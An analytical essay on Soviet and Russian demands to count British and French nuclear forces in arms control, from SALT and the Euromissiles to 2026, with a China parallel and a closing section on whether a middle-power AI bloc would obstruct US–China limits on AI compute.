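Every missile counts equally in this share, but a Soviet general had to consider which ones would survive an attack. Silos and airfields were fixed targets, while a submarine at sea was very hard to find. The 112 allied missiles that Kissinger counted in 1974 equalled less than 5 per cent of the Vladivostok ceiling but made up 15 per cent of the West's submarine missiles. Not all of those submarine missiles were hard to find, because some American and allied submarines were always in port.

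The importance of the two arsenals also depended on their targets. A single British submarine carried 16 missiles, equal to 0.7 per cent of the SALT II ceiling, but its main target was Moscow. According to Zubenko, France later planned to have two submarines fire from different directions, one near Greenland and the other near the Strait of Gibraltar.

But the United States had about 10,000 strategic warheads by the end of the 1970s and could have destroyed the same cities many times over. In a war involving all three Western powers, the British and French missiles would have added little to the damage. They mattered most if the United States stayed out, or if Britain or France fired first.

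Missile defences weakened a small force much more than a large one. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed the Soviet Union up to 100 interceptors around Moscow. One British submarine carried 48 Polaris warheads. If each interceptor had stopped one warhead, about half of them could have stopped every warhead on the submarine. Against several thousand American warheads, 100 interceptors would have made little difference.

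The historian Kristan Stoddart, whom Zubenko quotes, writes that if Britain had stopped trying to defeat Moscow's missile defences, tens of thousands of square miles around the city would have been safe from British missiles. Chevaline's decoys therefore made the British force more dangerous to Moscow in the early 1980s, even though it carried fewer warheads.

On these measures, the Soviet Union had good reason to take the two forces into account, but little reason to refuse a SALT treaty because of them. Zubenko adds that even with the British and French missiles included, the Western arsenal could carry a much smaller payload than the Soviet one.

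### What Western governments concluded

American intelligence thought that Moscow's main aim in the INF talks was to stop the American missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment*, from February 1983, said that blocking them would preserve the Soviet lead in this class of weapon and serve the longer-term aim of weakening NATO and dividing Western Europe from the United States. The paper described a real Soviet fear of the Pershing II, which could hit command centres and some strategic forces before Moscow had time to react, but no comparable fear of British or French missiles.

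Yet these analysts accepted part of the Soviet count. Their table of the missile balance in Europe listed 493 Soviet missiles and 162 NATO missiles, and all the NATO missiles were British or French. The US government was publicly saying that those missiles should not be included in the comparison.

The CIA also expected Moscow to bargain. It thought the Soviet Union might eventually accept fewer American cruise missiles if the United States gave up the Pershing II. Moscow could then insist on extra launchers of its own to offset the cruise missiles, on top of those that matched the British and French force. The CIA also thought Moscow might benefit from merging the INF talks with START. With the allied forces and American aircraft included, the two sides would have more room for "horse trading", as they had in SALT II.

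An unsigned paper from about March 1983 was more dismissive. It is in the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist who joined the National Security Council staff that year, in a Reagan Library folder titled *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc*. The paper listed the comparison between the SS-20 and British and French weapons among the themes of Soviet proposals "entirely lacking in serious content". As evidence that Moscow wanted no American missiles at all, it cited Vadim Zagladin, a Soviet party official who had told an Italian newspaper that even 30 or 40 Pershings would oblige the Soviet Union to take countermeasures.

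This paper is weak evidence about the British and French missiles, because it was written to help Washington win a public argument and does not examine the size of the allied forces. That purpose gave its author good reason to dismiss the Soviet comparison. The paper warns that a new American proposal would be "a grave mistake", since it would seem to concede that the zero option had been unrealistic. Another version in the same folder omits this warning.

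The two papers differed over whether Moscow would accept any American missiles. Events in 1983 supported the unsigned paper, since Kvitsinsky refused Nitze's suggestion of 100 that autumn. But the paper also predicted that by summer Moscow would make serious offers and ask NATO only to postpone its deployment, whereas Andropov kept asking NATO to cancel it.

Other Western observers were also suspicious, but not all dismissed the Soviet offers. An American policymaker told Time that one expected offer was "the long-anticipated next move in the Soviet peace offensive". Time reported that when Andropov offered in May 1983 to count warheads, the French newspaper *Le Monde* judged the offer probably propaganda, but Kohl thought it might lead to an agreement that year. On 1 November the British minister Timothy Raison told Parliament that the Russians were still insisting on a monopoly of the relevant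 missiles (Hansard, 1983).

The demand was a poor way to divide NATO, if that was Moscow's aim. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* argues that the Soviet Union indirectly strengthened the alliance by comparing its missiles with NATO's instead of America's. London and Paris might have stayed out of a dispute about American missiles alone, but they had to resist a demand about their own forces.

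### What Soviet officials said in private

The records of the Vladivostok summit are some of the best evidence of what Soviet leaders cared about, because American note-takers wrote them at the time. On the train from the airfield, Brezhnev complained to Ford that the American defence secretary had talked of sending two brigades with nuclear weapons to West Germany, and asked how he should explain that to the Soviet people. He did not mention British or French weapons in that conversation, according to the Ford Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974).

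By the next morning Brezhnev had accepted equal totals. The State Department record shows that he asked when he would get the promised American letter about the submarine base at Rota. He also appealed to equal security, this time to argue against long-range missiles on American bombers. Nobody brought up the allied missiles again in that morning's SALT discussion. After the summit, the agreed summary, the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, kept the phrase "equality and equal security" from Moscow's draft.

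Kissinger recalled that before the summit Brezhnev had seemed worried mainly about the British missiles and willing to overlook the French ones. Zubenko suggests this may have been because the British missiles were better or because Britain was closer to the United States. A concern about better missiles fits a military motive, since the British ones had a longer range. Britain's closeness to the United States fits a search for leverage, because Washington supplied Britain's missiles and had much less influence over France's.

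Soviet memoirs were mostly written after the Euromissile crisis had ended badly for Moscow, so the memoirists had reason to blame one another. Kornienko's remark about facing four other nuclear powers at once is the clearest statement of security concern. But he added that those powers had about 10 million people under arms, which suggests he was thinking more of their combined strength than of British Polaris missiles or French submarines.

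Soviet generals had a more specific reason to worry, judging by a conversation that Dobrynin described. In 1983 Akhromeyev told him that in a war Soviet conventional forces should be able to crush America's European allies and advance to the English Channel. Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons as a last resort to deter just this kind of attack. Any general who planned for it had to take those weapons seriously, even though the danger would have resulted from the Soviet Union's own actions.

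Extra SS-20s would not have solved that problem, because they could have hit the French silos and the submarine bases but not submarines at sea. Moscow also seems to have built the missile for other reasons. Vitaly Kataev, an official in the party's central apparatus who dealt with the arms industry, recalled that design bureaus and factories had pushed hard for it. He said a few party secretaries and the defence minister had made the decision without expert advice.

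Kornienko and Dobrynin both thought Moscow had missed a chance to avoid the crisis. According to Kornienko, West European governments were willing between 1977 and 1979 to accept the SS-20 if the total number of Soviet launchers did not rise. The Soviet Union could have kept several hundred launchers, more than enough to match the roughly 150 British and French missiles, and the United States would probably have had no reason to deploy its own. The marshals objected, above all the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. This arrangement would have been enough if they had mainly wanted to offset the British and French forces.

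In January 1983, two weeks after offering to match the British and French missiles, Andropov rejected the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's suggestion that the Warsaw Pact freeze its military spending. He said the United States wanted "to leave us defenseless" and that Reagan was calling for a crusade. This private complaint was about Washington, though he was using almost the same language in public about the British and French missiles.

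### A real concern that Moscow could trade

Soviet planners may have worried about British and French nuclear forces even though Soviet negotiators were willing to give up the demand to count them for something they wanted more. This mixed view fits the record best, though the balance between security concern and bargaining changed from one set of talks to another. At Vladivostok, Brezhnev dropped the demand in exchange for more freedom on heavy missiles. Between 1981 and 1983, Soviet negotiators used it mainly as a lever against new American missiles. Soviet generals probably worried about British and French missiles, but they worried more about the Pershing II and protecting their own SS-20s.

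Moscow traded the demand away, but it may still have been sincere, since governments also trade away things they value. A better test is whether Soviet officials took the two arsenals into account when they had nothing to gain from saying so. Yuri Nazarkine, who headed the Soviet delegation in START, told Zubenko that after SALT Moscow had decided it could not bring Britain and France into the talks. But he said the Soviet military always considered their arsenals when it calculated possible ceilings with the United States. General Gromov told the Russian parliament much the same when it debated START.

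If they were right, the concern continued after the demand was dropped, which would be hard to explain if the concern had been only a tactic. But both men were speaking afterwards, and a general defending a treaty in parliament had reason to say that the military had overlooked nothing. Marshal Sokolov's remark to the Politburo in February 1987 is better evidence. He brought up the British and French missiles in private, four months after Gorbachev had offered to stop counting them, so he cannot have been trying to put pressure on Washington.

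The figures Soviet officials used in the talks are inconclusive evidence of whether the British and French arsenals were a real security concern, since Semenov's were accurate but Gromyko's and some of Andropov's were not. Soviet General Staff papers from 1974 or 1983 could be stronger evidence. If military planners set aside weapons for British and French targets, and set aside more as the allied forces improved, the concern was part of military planning. If they ignored the two arsenals until politicians needed an argument against American missiles, the demand was mostly tactical.

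Moscow wanted 200 extra launchers in return for dropping the demand in 1974, but settled for none in 1987, when Britain and France were planning to add hundreds of warheads. If its concern had been a steady military one, it should have asked for more as the allied forces grew. This counts against such a concern, unless Gorbachev's belief that there would be no war with Britain or France had made the numbers unimportant to him.

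Moscow may also have gained more from the complaint than it would have from resolving it. Zubenko notes that leaving Britain and France out of the agreements spared the Soviet Union limits on its tactical nuclear weapons. If the two countries had joined the talks, they would probably have asked for limits on the Soviet weapons aimed at them.

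## The demand since 2013, and the American demand to include China

In the 2000s Russia hardly mentioned British and French nuclear weapons. It signed strategic treaties with the United States in 2002 and 2010 without asking for compensation for them. Zubenko suggests that Moscow held back because Britain and France were cutting their forces unilaterally and because it did not yet see NATO as an immediate nuclear threat. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation for New START, the 2010 treaty, told her that Moscow had also been short of time.

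### Obama's offer

On 19 June 2013 President Barack Obama proposed in Berlin that the United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below New START's limit of 1,550. Moscow had ruled this out three weeks earlier, when Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia could not "endlessly negotiate" cuts with Washington while other countries strengthened their forces (RIA Novosti, *Russia Calls For Multilateral Nuclear Cuts*, 2013). Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, repeated the point on the day of the speech (AFP, *Moscow gives Obama's nuclear cuts proposal cool reception*, 2013), and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, confirmed it the next day (OSW, a Warsaw research centre, *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative*, 2013).

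Lavrov's reason, given on 22 June, was that further cuts would bring Russia and the United States down to "levels comparable" with the arsenals of other countries. Brookings' *Moscow should stop stonewalling on arms cuts* replied that the two countries still had more than 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, while France, in third place, had about 300.

Brookings was right about Britain and France taken separately, but together their warheads equalled about 27 per cent of New START's ceiling and would have equalled about 41 per cent of the ceiling Obama proposed. Lavrov exaggerated, but each American and Russian cut did make the British and French forces matter more.

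British and French weapons were only one of Moscow's objections. In his reply to the Berlin speech, Ryabkov also raised American missile defence, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted. PONARS Eurasia's *Why Russia undermines the norm of nuclear disarmament* adds American plans for space weapons and for long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Russia also had no detailed alternative. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) observed that neither politicians nor experts had made practical proposals for multilateral cuts or found any incentive that would persuade other nuclear states to join.

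### The suspension and end of New START

The United States and Russia met New START's limits by February 2018. Zubenko dates Russia's renewed campaign for multilateral talks to that year, although one of the statements she quotes comes from a UN debate in October 2017. That statement called for a dialogue among "all states without exception" that had military nuclear potential. This went well beyond the Soviet demand, since it would also have brought in China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

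President Vladimir Putin returned to the narrower demand on 21 February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START. Earlier that month, NATO had called on Russia to readmit American inspectors. Putin told parliament that NATO was in effect asking to join the treaty, and that he did not mind. He said that before Russia came back to the subject, it had to know how to account for British and French arsenals as part of "the Alliance's combined offensive capabilities".

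Buzhinsky (2023), in *Comment by Gen. Buzhinsky on Address*, concluded that this condition amounted to leaving the treaty. But he expected the agreed levels to hold, as they had under the unratified SALT II, and Moscow said it would keep to them. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same, without making British or French weapons a condition.

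Russia was therefore willing to accept equal limits without compensation even after making the demand. Putin's other complaints in 2023 better explain the timing of the suspension. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", neither of which had much to do with the number of British and French warheads.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, President Donald Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China.

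### What Russian officials were asking for in late 2026

Grigory Berdennikov, who led Russia's delegation to the nuclear test ban talks, took the hardest line. Lenta.ru's *В России назвали условие для обсуждения контроля над вооружениями* (2026) reports his remarks at a conference on 10 September. He called a three-power format "absolutely insufficient" and said that every nuclear power had to take part, above all America's NATO allies. Otherwise, he argued, Russia, China and the United States would limit their weapons while Britain and France built up theirs with American support. Semenov had raised much the same worry in 1972.

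The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, asked for less than Berdennikov, who wanted Britain and France to take part in the talks. On 20 October Peskov said that it was for Russia to talk to the Americans, but that the talks could not leave aside the nuclear potential of European countries, chiefly Britain and France (RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026)). His wording would allow a two-party treaty that took account of British and French weapons, which is what Brezhnev had wanted.

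On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a senior member of the upper house of parliament and a former ambassador to France, confirmed that the demand still stood. He said that if cuts ever resumed, adding up "the total Western potential" would be essential. He also claimed that the French and British arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs (Алешин 2026, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*).

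The claim is false for most of that period. Zubenko puts the French arsenal at 540 to 600 warheads at the end of the Cold War and about 290 in 2025. Britain was also cutting its arsenal until 2021, when it raised its warhead ceiling to 260. Meshkov would have been right to say that both countries had changed direction since then.

Russian negotiators have also made a demand about whom British and French nuclear weapons protect. It appears in a document dated 10 November, obtained by The New York Times, that lists Moscow's terms for peace in Ukraine. According to PRO TV Chișinău's *Putin cere Marii Britanii să renunțe la protecția nucleară a Europei* (2026), Britain and France would have to stop extending nuclear protection to other European countries, and NATO forces would return to their 1997 positions. Nikitas (2026), in *«Πυρηνικό τελεσίγραφο» Πούτιν για ειρήνη στην Ουκρανία*, also describes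 the document. The demand on Britain and France would neither count nor reduce their warheads, and the Soviet Union had not made it in any of its official offers on SALT or the Euromissiles.

### Forward deterrence

Moscow was reacting to a change in French policy. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced at the Île Longue submarine base that France would adopt "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*). OSW's *Sovereign yet forward oriented towards Europe* (2026) explains that allies will take part in French nuclear exercises, and that aircraft from France's strategic forces will fly over allied countries and deploy to them for short periods. Macron named Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. France does not plan to station nuclear weapons abroad.

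By September Britain and Norway had joined too, and Finland had decided to, according to Колиниченко (2026), in *Гатилов*.

Macron also ordered more warheads but did not say how many. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* describes this as the first increase since 1992 and links the new policy to the war in Ukraine and to shifting American priorities. France will also stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Macron goes nuclear with increases to French warhead arsenal* (2026).

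French officials describe this as an adjustment of existing doctrine. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* says that the fundamental principles have not changed in more than sixty years. Fayet (2026), a French analyst, traces the idea that events abroad could affect France's vital interests to a 1972 defence white paper. According to the Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée*, Macron stressed that the plan would complement NATO's deterrent.

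The new policy strengthens the Russian case for counting French weapons in one respect. In the 1980s France could say that its force protected only France. It can hardly say that now, because ten other countries have joined or are joining its deterrence plans.

But Macron acted partly because Europeans doubt that the United States would defend them. If French weapons are meant for a war that the United States might stay out of, it makes less sense to count them against the American limit. Russia would face those weapons either way, so its security concern may be justified even though a US–Russian treaty is a poor place to address it.

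### Why London and Paris still stay out

Zubenko found no official public reply from Britain or France to Russia's calls for multilateral talks. A British diplomat told her privately that Britain accepts it will eventually have to join such negotiations, and that this was one reason for its research on how to verify disarmament. But he said that Britain, France and the United States would never agree to share a ceiling. He preferred talks among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which also include Russia and China.

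In 1983 Britain promised to review its position after "very substantial" superpower cuts. New START allowed the two superpowers a combined 3,100 strategic warheads, over 80 per cent fewer than they had in 1983, though it undercounted the weapons on bombers. Britain and France still did not join, which suggests that the size of the superpower arsenals was not the only obstacle.

The diplomat also told Zubenko that the sources of instability in Europe would have to be dealt with first, starting with limits on conventional forces. Mitterrand had asked for something similar in 1983, but Britain had not.

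France has shown more interest in talks on shorter-range missiles. After the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, Macron said that France would support a wider treaty and that Europeans had to be among its signatories. Zubenko notes that neither Macron's defence minister nor his generals took this up.

### China in the position of Britain and France

Washington spent two decades telling Moscow that a treaty between two states should not depend on a third state's weapons. It now wants China to join a limit with Russia. Beijing refuses, arguing as London and Paris used to that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

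| | Britain and France, 1983 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the issue | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| What it wanted | To count their weapons, without limiting them | China's own acceptance of limits |
| Size | About 300 warheads | More than 600 |
| Size of each large arsenal | About 9,000 strategic warheads | More than 5,000 warheads of all kinds |
| Expected growth | To more than 1,200 in about ten years | To 1,500 by 2035, on an American estimate |
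| Condition for joining | Large superpower cuts, with no figure | Deep American and Russian cuts first |

China has a stronger reason to refuse than Britain had, because Washington is asking Beijing to restrict its own weapons. China also has no alliance with Russia that commits either to defend the other.

The argument from size is weaker for China, however, than it was for Britain and France. The Chinese arsenal is about 12 per cent as large as the American or the Russian one, compared with about 3 per cent for the two allies in 1983. If it reaches 1,500 warheads, it will be almost as large as the deployed force that New START allowed each party, although some of those warheads will probably be in storage.

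Britain and France together also have about as many warheads as China. France's 290 warheads in 2025 and Britain's ceiling of 260 add up to 550, or 11 per cent of 5,000. An American negotiator who insists that China's 600 warheads are too many to leave out will find it hard to justify leaving out 550 allied ones. The best reply is that China's force is growing quickly, but France is also adding warheads and will not say how many.

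American planners worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time. Zubenko points out that if Washington brings China into a treaty for this reason, Moscow can make the same argument about the United States, Britain and France. If Washington and Moscow both asked for allowances on these grounds, their claims would conflict, as they would have in the 1970s if both had asked to match China. Washington has not asked for an allowance. It wants China to accept a limit, which would avoid the conflict if China agreed.

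China may have become slightly more flexible. Trump told Fox News in November that when he asks China to stop building, the reply is "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If he reported this accurately, China has put a figure on its condition, which Britain and France never did with theirs. A cut of that size would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China, but Trump called it "a hard thing" to do.

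### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump made that remark on 19 November 2026, shortly before he met Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that in their joint statement they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

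The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised only that officials would stay in touch.

In a statement released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noticed that he left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission may mean that China is willing to discuss limits earlier than before, but it is weak evidence on its own, and Beijing has not announced any change.

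Russia took part although Britain and France were absent, ten weeks after Berdennikov had called a three-power format insufficient. Moscow is evidently willing to discuss risk without them. Two weeks later, Meshkov repeated that any new cuts would have to take account of British and French nuclear weapons.

### Proposals for wider talks

One idea is to separate talks on weapons in Europe from talks on strategic weapons. Zubenko thinks Russia might now negotiate limits on intermediate-range and shorter-range weapons in Europe with Britain, France and Germany. This would give Europeans a say over the missiles aimed at them, which they did not have in the INF talks. But Gorbachev made London and Paris a similar offer in 1985, when relations were better, and they refused it within days. On 4 December 2026 Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors over an alleged call that both governments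 say never took place. The two governments replied in *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), accusing Moscow of "irresponsible nuclear threats".

A variant would have Britain and France talk to China instead. Modern Diplomacy's *London and Paris Could Hold the Keys to U.S.–China Nuclear Dialogue* argues that Beijing might speak more freely to countries with arsenals closer in size to its own, and that Washington would learn something from the talks. The talks would not soon produce arms control, as the article acknowledges, and they would leave out the United States, China's main nuclear rival.

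Britain and France could publish more about their forces without accepting a limit. In 2014 the Carnegie Endowment counted their openness among the reasons to begin with them. That reason mostly no longer applies to France. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, has accused both countries of an opaque build-up. Openness is also riskier for a small nuclear power than for a large one, because an enemy that knows how few warheads could get through may be less afraid of them.

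Talks among all five powers on reducing risk, which the British diplomat preferred, would be the easiest to arrange. They could cover warnings of missile tests or contacts between armed forces, and nobody would have to decide which weapons count against each country's ceiling. But because they would set no ceilings, they would not replace New START. The five governments adopted the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence together in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

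Meshkov's proposal of a combined Western total would meet the Russian demand most directly. Under New START's ceiling of 1,550, the roughly 420 British and French warheads would leave the United States with 1,130. Washington would have to accept fewer warheads than Russia while China builds up. The three allies would also have to agree on how to divide the total, and the United States or Britain would have to give up a warhead for each one France added. According to the British diplomat, none of them would accept that.

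### Third parties or bad relations?

The immediate obstacle is poor relations between the governments. The United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. China held its last arms control meeting with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither decision was about a third country's nuclear weapons. Berdennikov himself said the war had to be settled first, and doubted that the Russian public would understand arms control while it went on.

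Russia's behaviour since 2010 fits this explanation. Britain and France had about as many warheads when Russia signed New START that year as when it suspended the treaty in 2023. Russia's relations with the West changed far more over the same period.

But worse relations also make the Russian demand harder to drop. Gorbachev could give it up because he believed that war with Britain or France was impossible. Putin's government has watched both countries send Ukraine long-range missiles, and it is unlikely to tell its generals that such a war is impossible. Moscow might still set the demand aside for a treaty that kept the old limits, as Putin was ready to do in 2025. It would be less likely to do so for deep cuts, which would make British and French forces a larger share of the nuclear arsenal it faces.

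Peace in Ukraine would do less to settle the American demand to include China, because Washington is concerned about the growth of the Chinese arsenal, which does not depend on the war. If Trump insists on this demand and Beijing keeps refusing, their disagreement could prevent a new US–Russian treaty even after relations between Washington and Moscow had improved.

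## Would a middle-power AI bloc obstruct US–China limits? The main views

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become or on how much compute it may use. A treaty setting such a limit exists only in proposals, and the third group of developers that might obstruct it is also mostly a proposal.

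### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The dialogue came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, said that the two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet next in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House added that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua kept calling it AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

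Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had not wanted more. During the visit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials also kept their export controls on advanced chips out of the preparatory talks. Those controls restrict China's compute, but the United States accepts no equivalent restriction.

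Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they and Putin also issued their nuclear declaration. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi saw value in at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In RIA Novosti's version, Trump said they had agreed to work out joint safety measures. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that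 regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The most specific promise concerns armed force. Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful a system either country could build. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, with new rules that also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

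### What a limit might look like

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

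The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could not train new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low. By the draft's own estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and it was already well behind the best models by late 2026.

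To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

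Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, "the next closest actor" would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would therefore offer other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join, but they acknowledge that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

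Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement might end. Finke assumes a cap on training computation that members would raise in steps. After a fixed period, a new organisation would specify what developers must achieve before the cap could rise.

In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign the agreement, while a few states with weaker but real AI capability stay out and come under pressure to join. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as when an outsider buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. With a longer notice period, the outsider might finish the data centre before members could leave.

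The two designs differ on whether the middle powers would belong from the start. In Scher and colleagues' draft, they would start outside the council and join an agreement that the United States and China already led. In Finke's scenario, Britain, France, Germany and Canada would be members from the start, but Japan and South Korea, which do not belong to NATO, might not be. In that case, the limit would bind the European members of a joint AI project but not the East Asian ones.

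### What the middle powers might build

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for countries building frontier models together. Its 29 authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. That leaves about 10 per cent for all countries other than the United States and China, including the EU's members, which is two-thirds of China's share.

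The blueprint argues that no mid-sized economy can reach the frontier alone but that a group might do so within a few years. The members would pool their data centres, share the expensive first stage of training, and concentrate on research that depends less on scale. The blueprint compares the project to Airbus and to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count can include people who have moved to American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to come home.

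Governments have started smaller projects of their own, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes several of them. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories". It hopes to combine €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors. The total is about $35 billion, or 5 per cent of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and industry and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea is paying competing groups of companies to develop Korean models. The country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

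Brookings concludes that the middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole AI industry and should not try. It supports some joint training runs, but mainly to give countries enough choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination. It thinks the best opportunities are in systems for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the software. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions.

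Two Carnegie Endowment articles are also cautious. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) treat joint frontier development as one option among several. The right choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives.

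### A reason for both leaders to refuse

If the United States and China stopped advancing their AI at the same level, a European and East Asian bloc that was the next closest developer and carried on might overtake both within a few years. Both would then have given up their lead without preventing the dangerous system the agreement was meant to stop. Either government might refuse to sign if it foresaw this.

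If the United States and China signed anyway, the bloc could still cause the agreement to end. Finke's withdrawal clause is designed for almost exactly this case. Finke adds that members might be able to leave even without the clause, because international law sometimes releases states from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. An outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

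China would have a further reason to worry, because the bloc's likely members are friends of the United States. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have all signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Chinese officials might suspect that whatever the bloc built would help Washington.

The main premises of this argument come from Finke and from Scher and colleagues, though none of them concludes that the leaders would refuse. Finke designs an agreement to cope with outsiders, and Scher and colleagues believe the United States and China could together bring other developers in or suppress their work.

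Washington seems better able than Beijing to restrain a middle-power AI bloc. A bloc that trains its models on Nvidia chips needs American permission to buy them, and Brookings warns that Washington might threaten to restrict supplies even to a modest middle-power project. China could withhold rare earths, but it does not supply the bloc's advanced chips, so it would largely have to trust Washington to restrain America's allies. China would therefore have a better reason than the United States to refuse a limit that did not cover the bloc.

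The bloc might join a US–China limit on AI. The blueprint aims to give the bloc's members more influence over how the world governs AI, and governments that want this influence might accept a limit they had helped to write.

### Too small to matter

Another view is that the United States and China would not give up an agreement they wanted because of a competitor far behind them. By the blueprint's figures, the European Union has a third of China's computing capacity and a fifteenth of America's. The doubts at Brookings and Carnegie support this view. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also supports it. The paper treats AI independence as unattainable for middle powers and recommends partnerships in which each country contributes what it does well. Such a group might never train a model large enough to worry the United States or China.

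These writers mainly ask whether middle powers can keep up while the leaders continue to advance. A limit would slow or stop the leaders, which would give a developer with fewer chips time to catch up.

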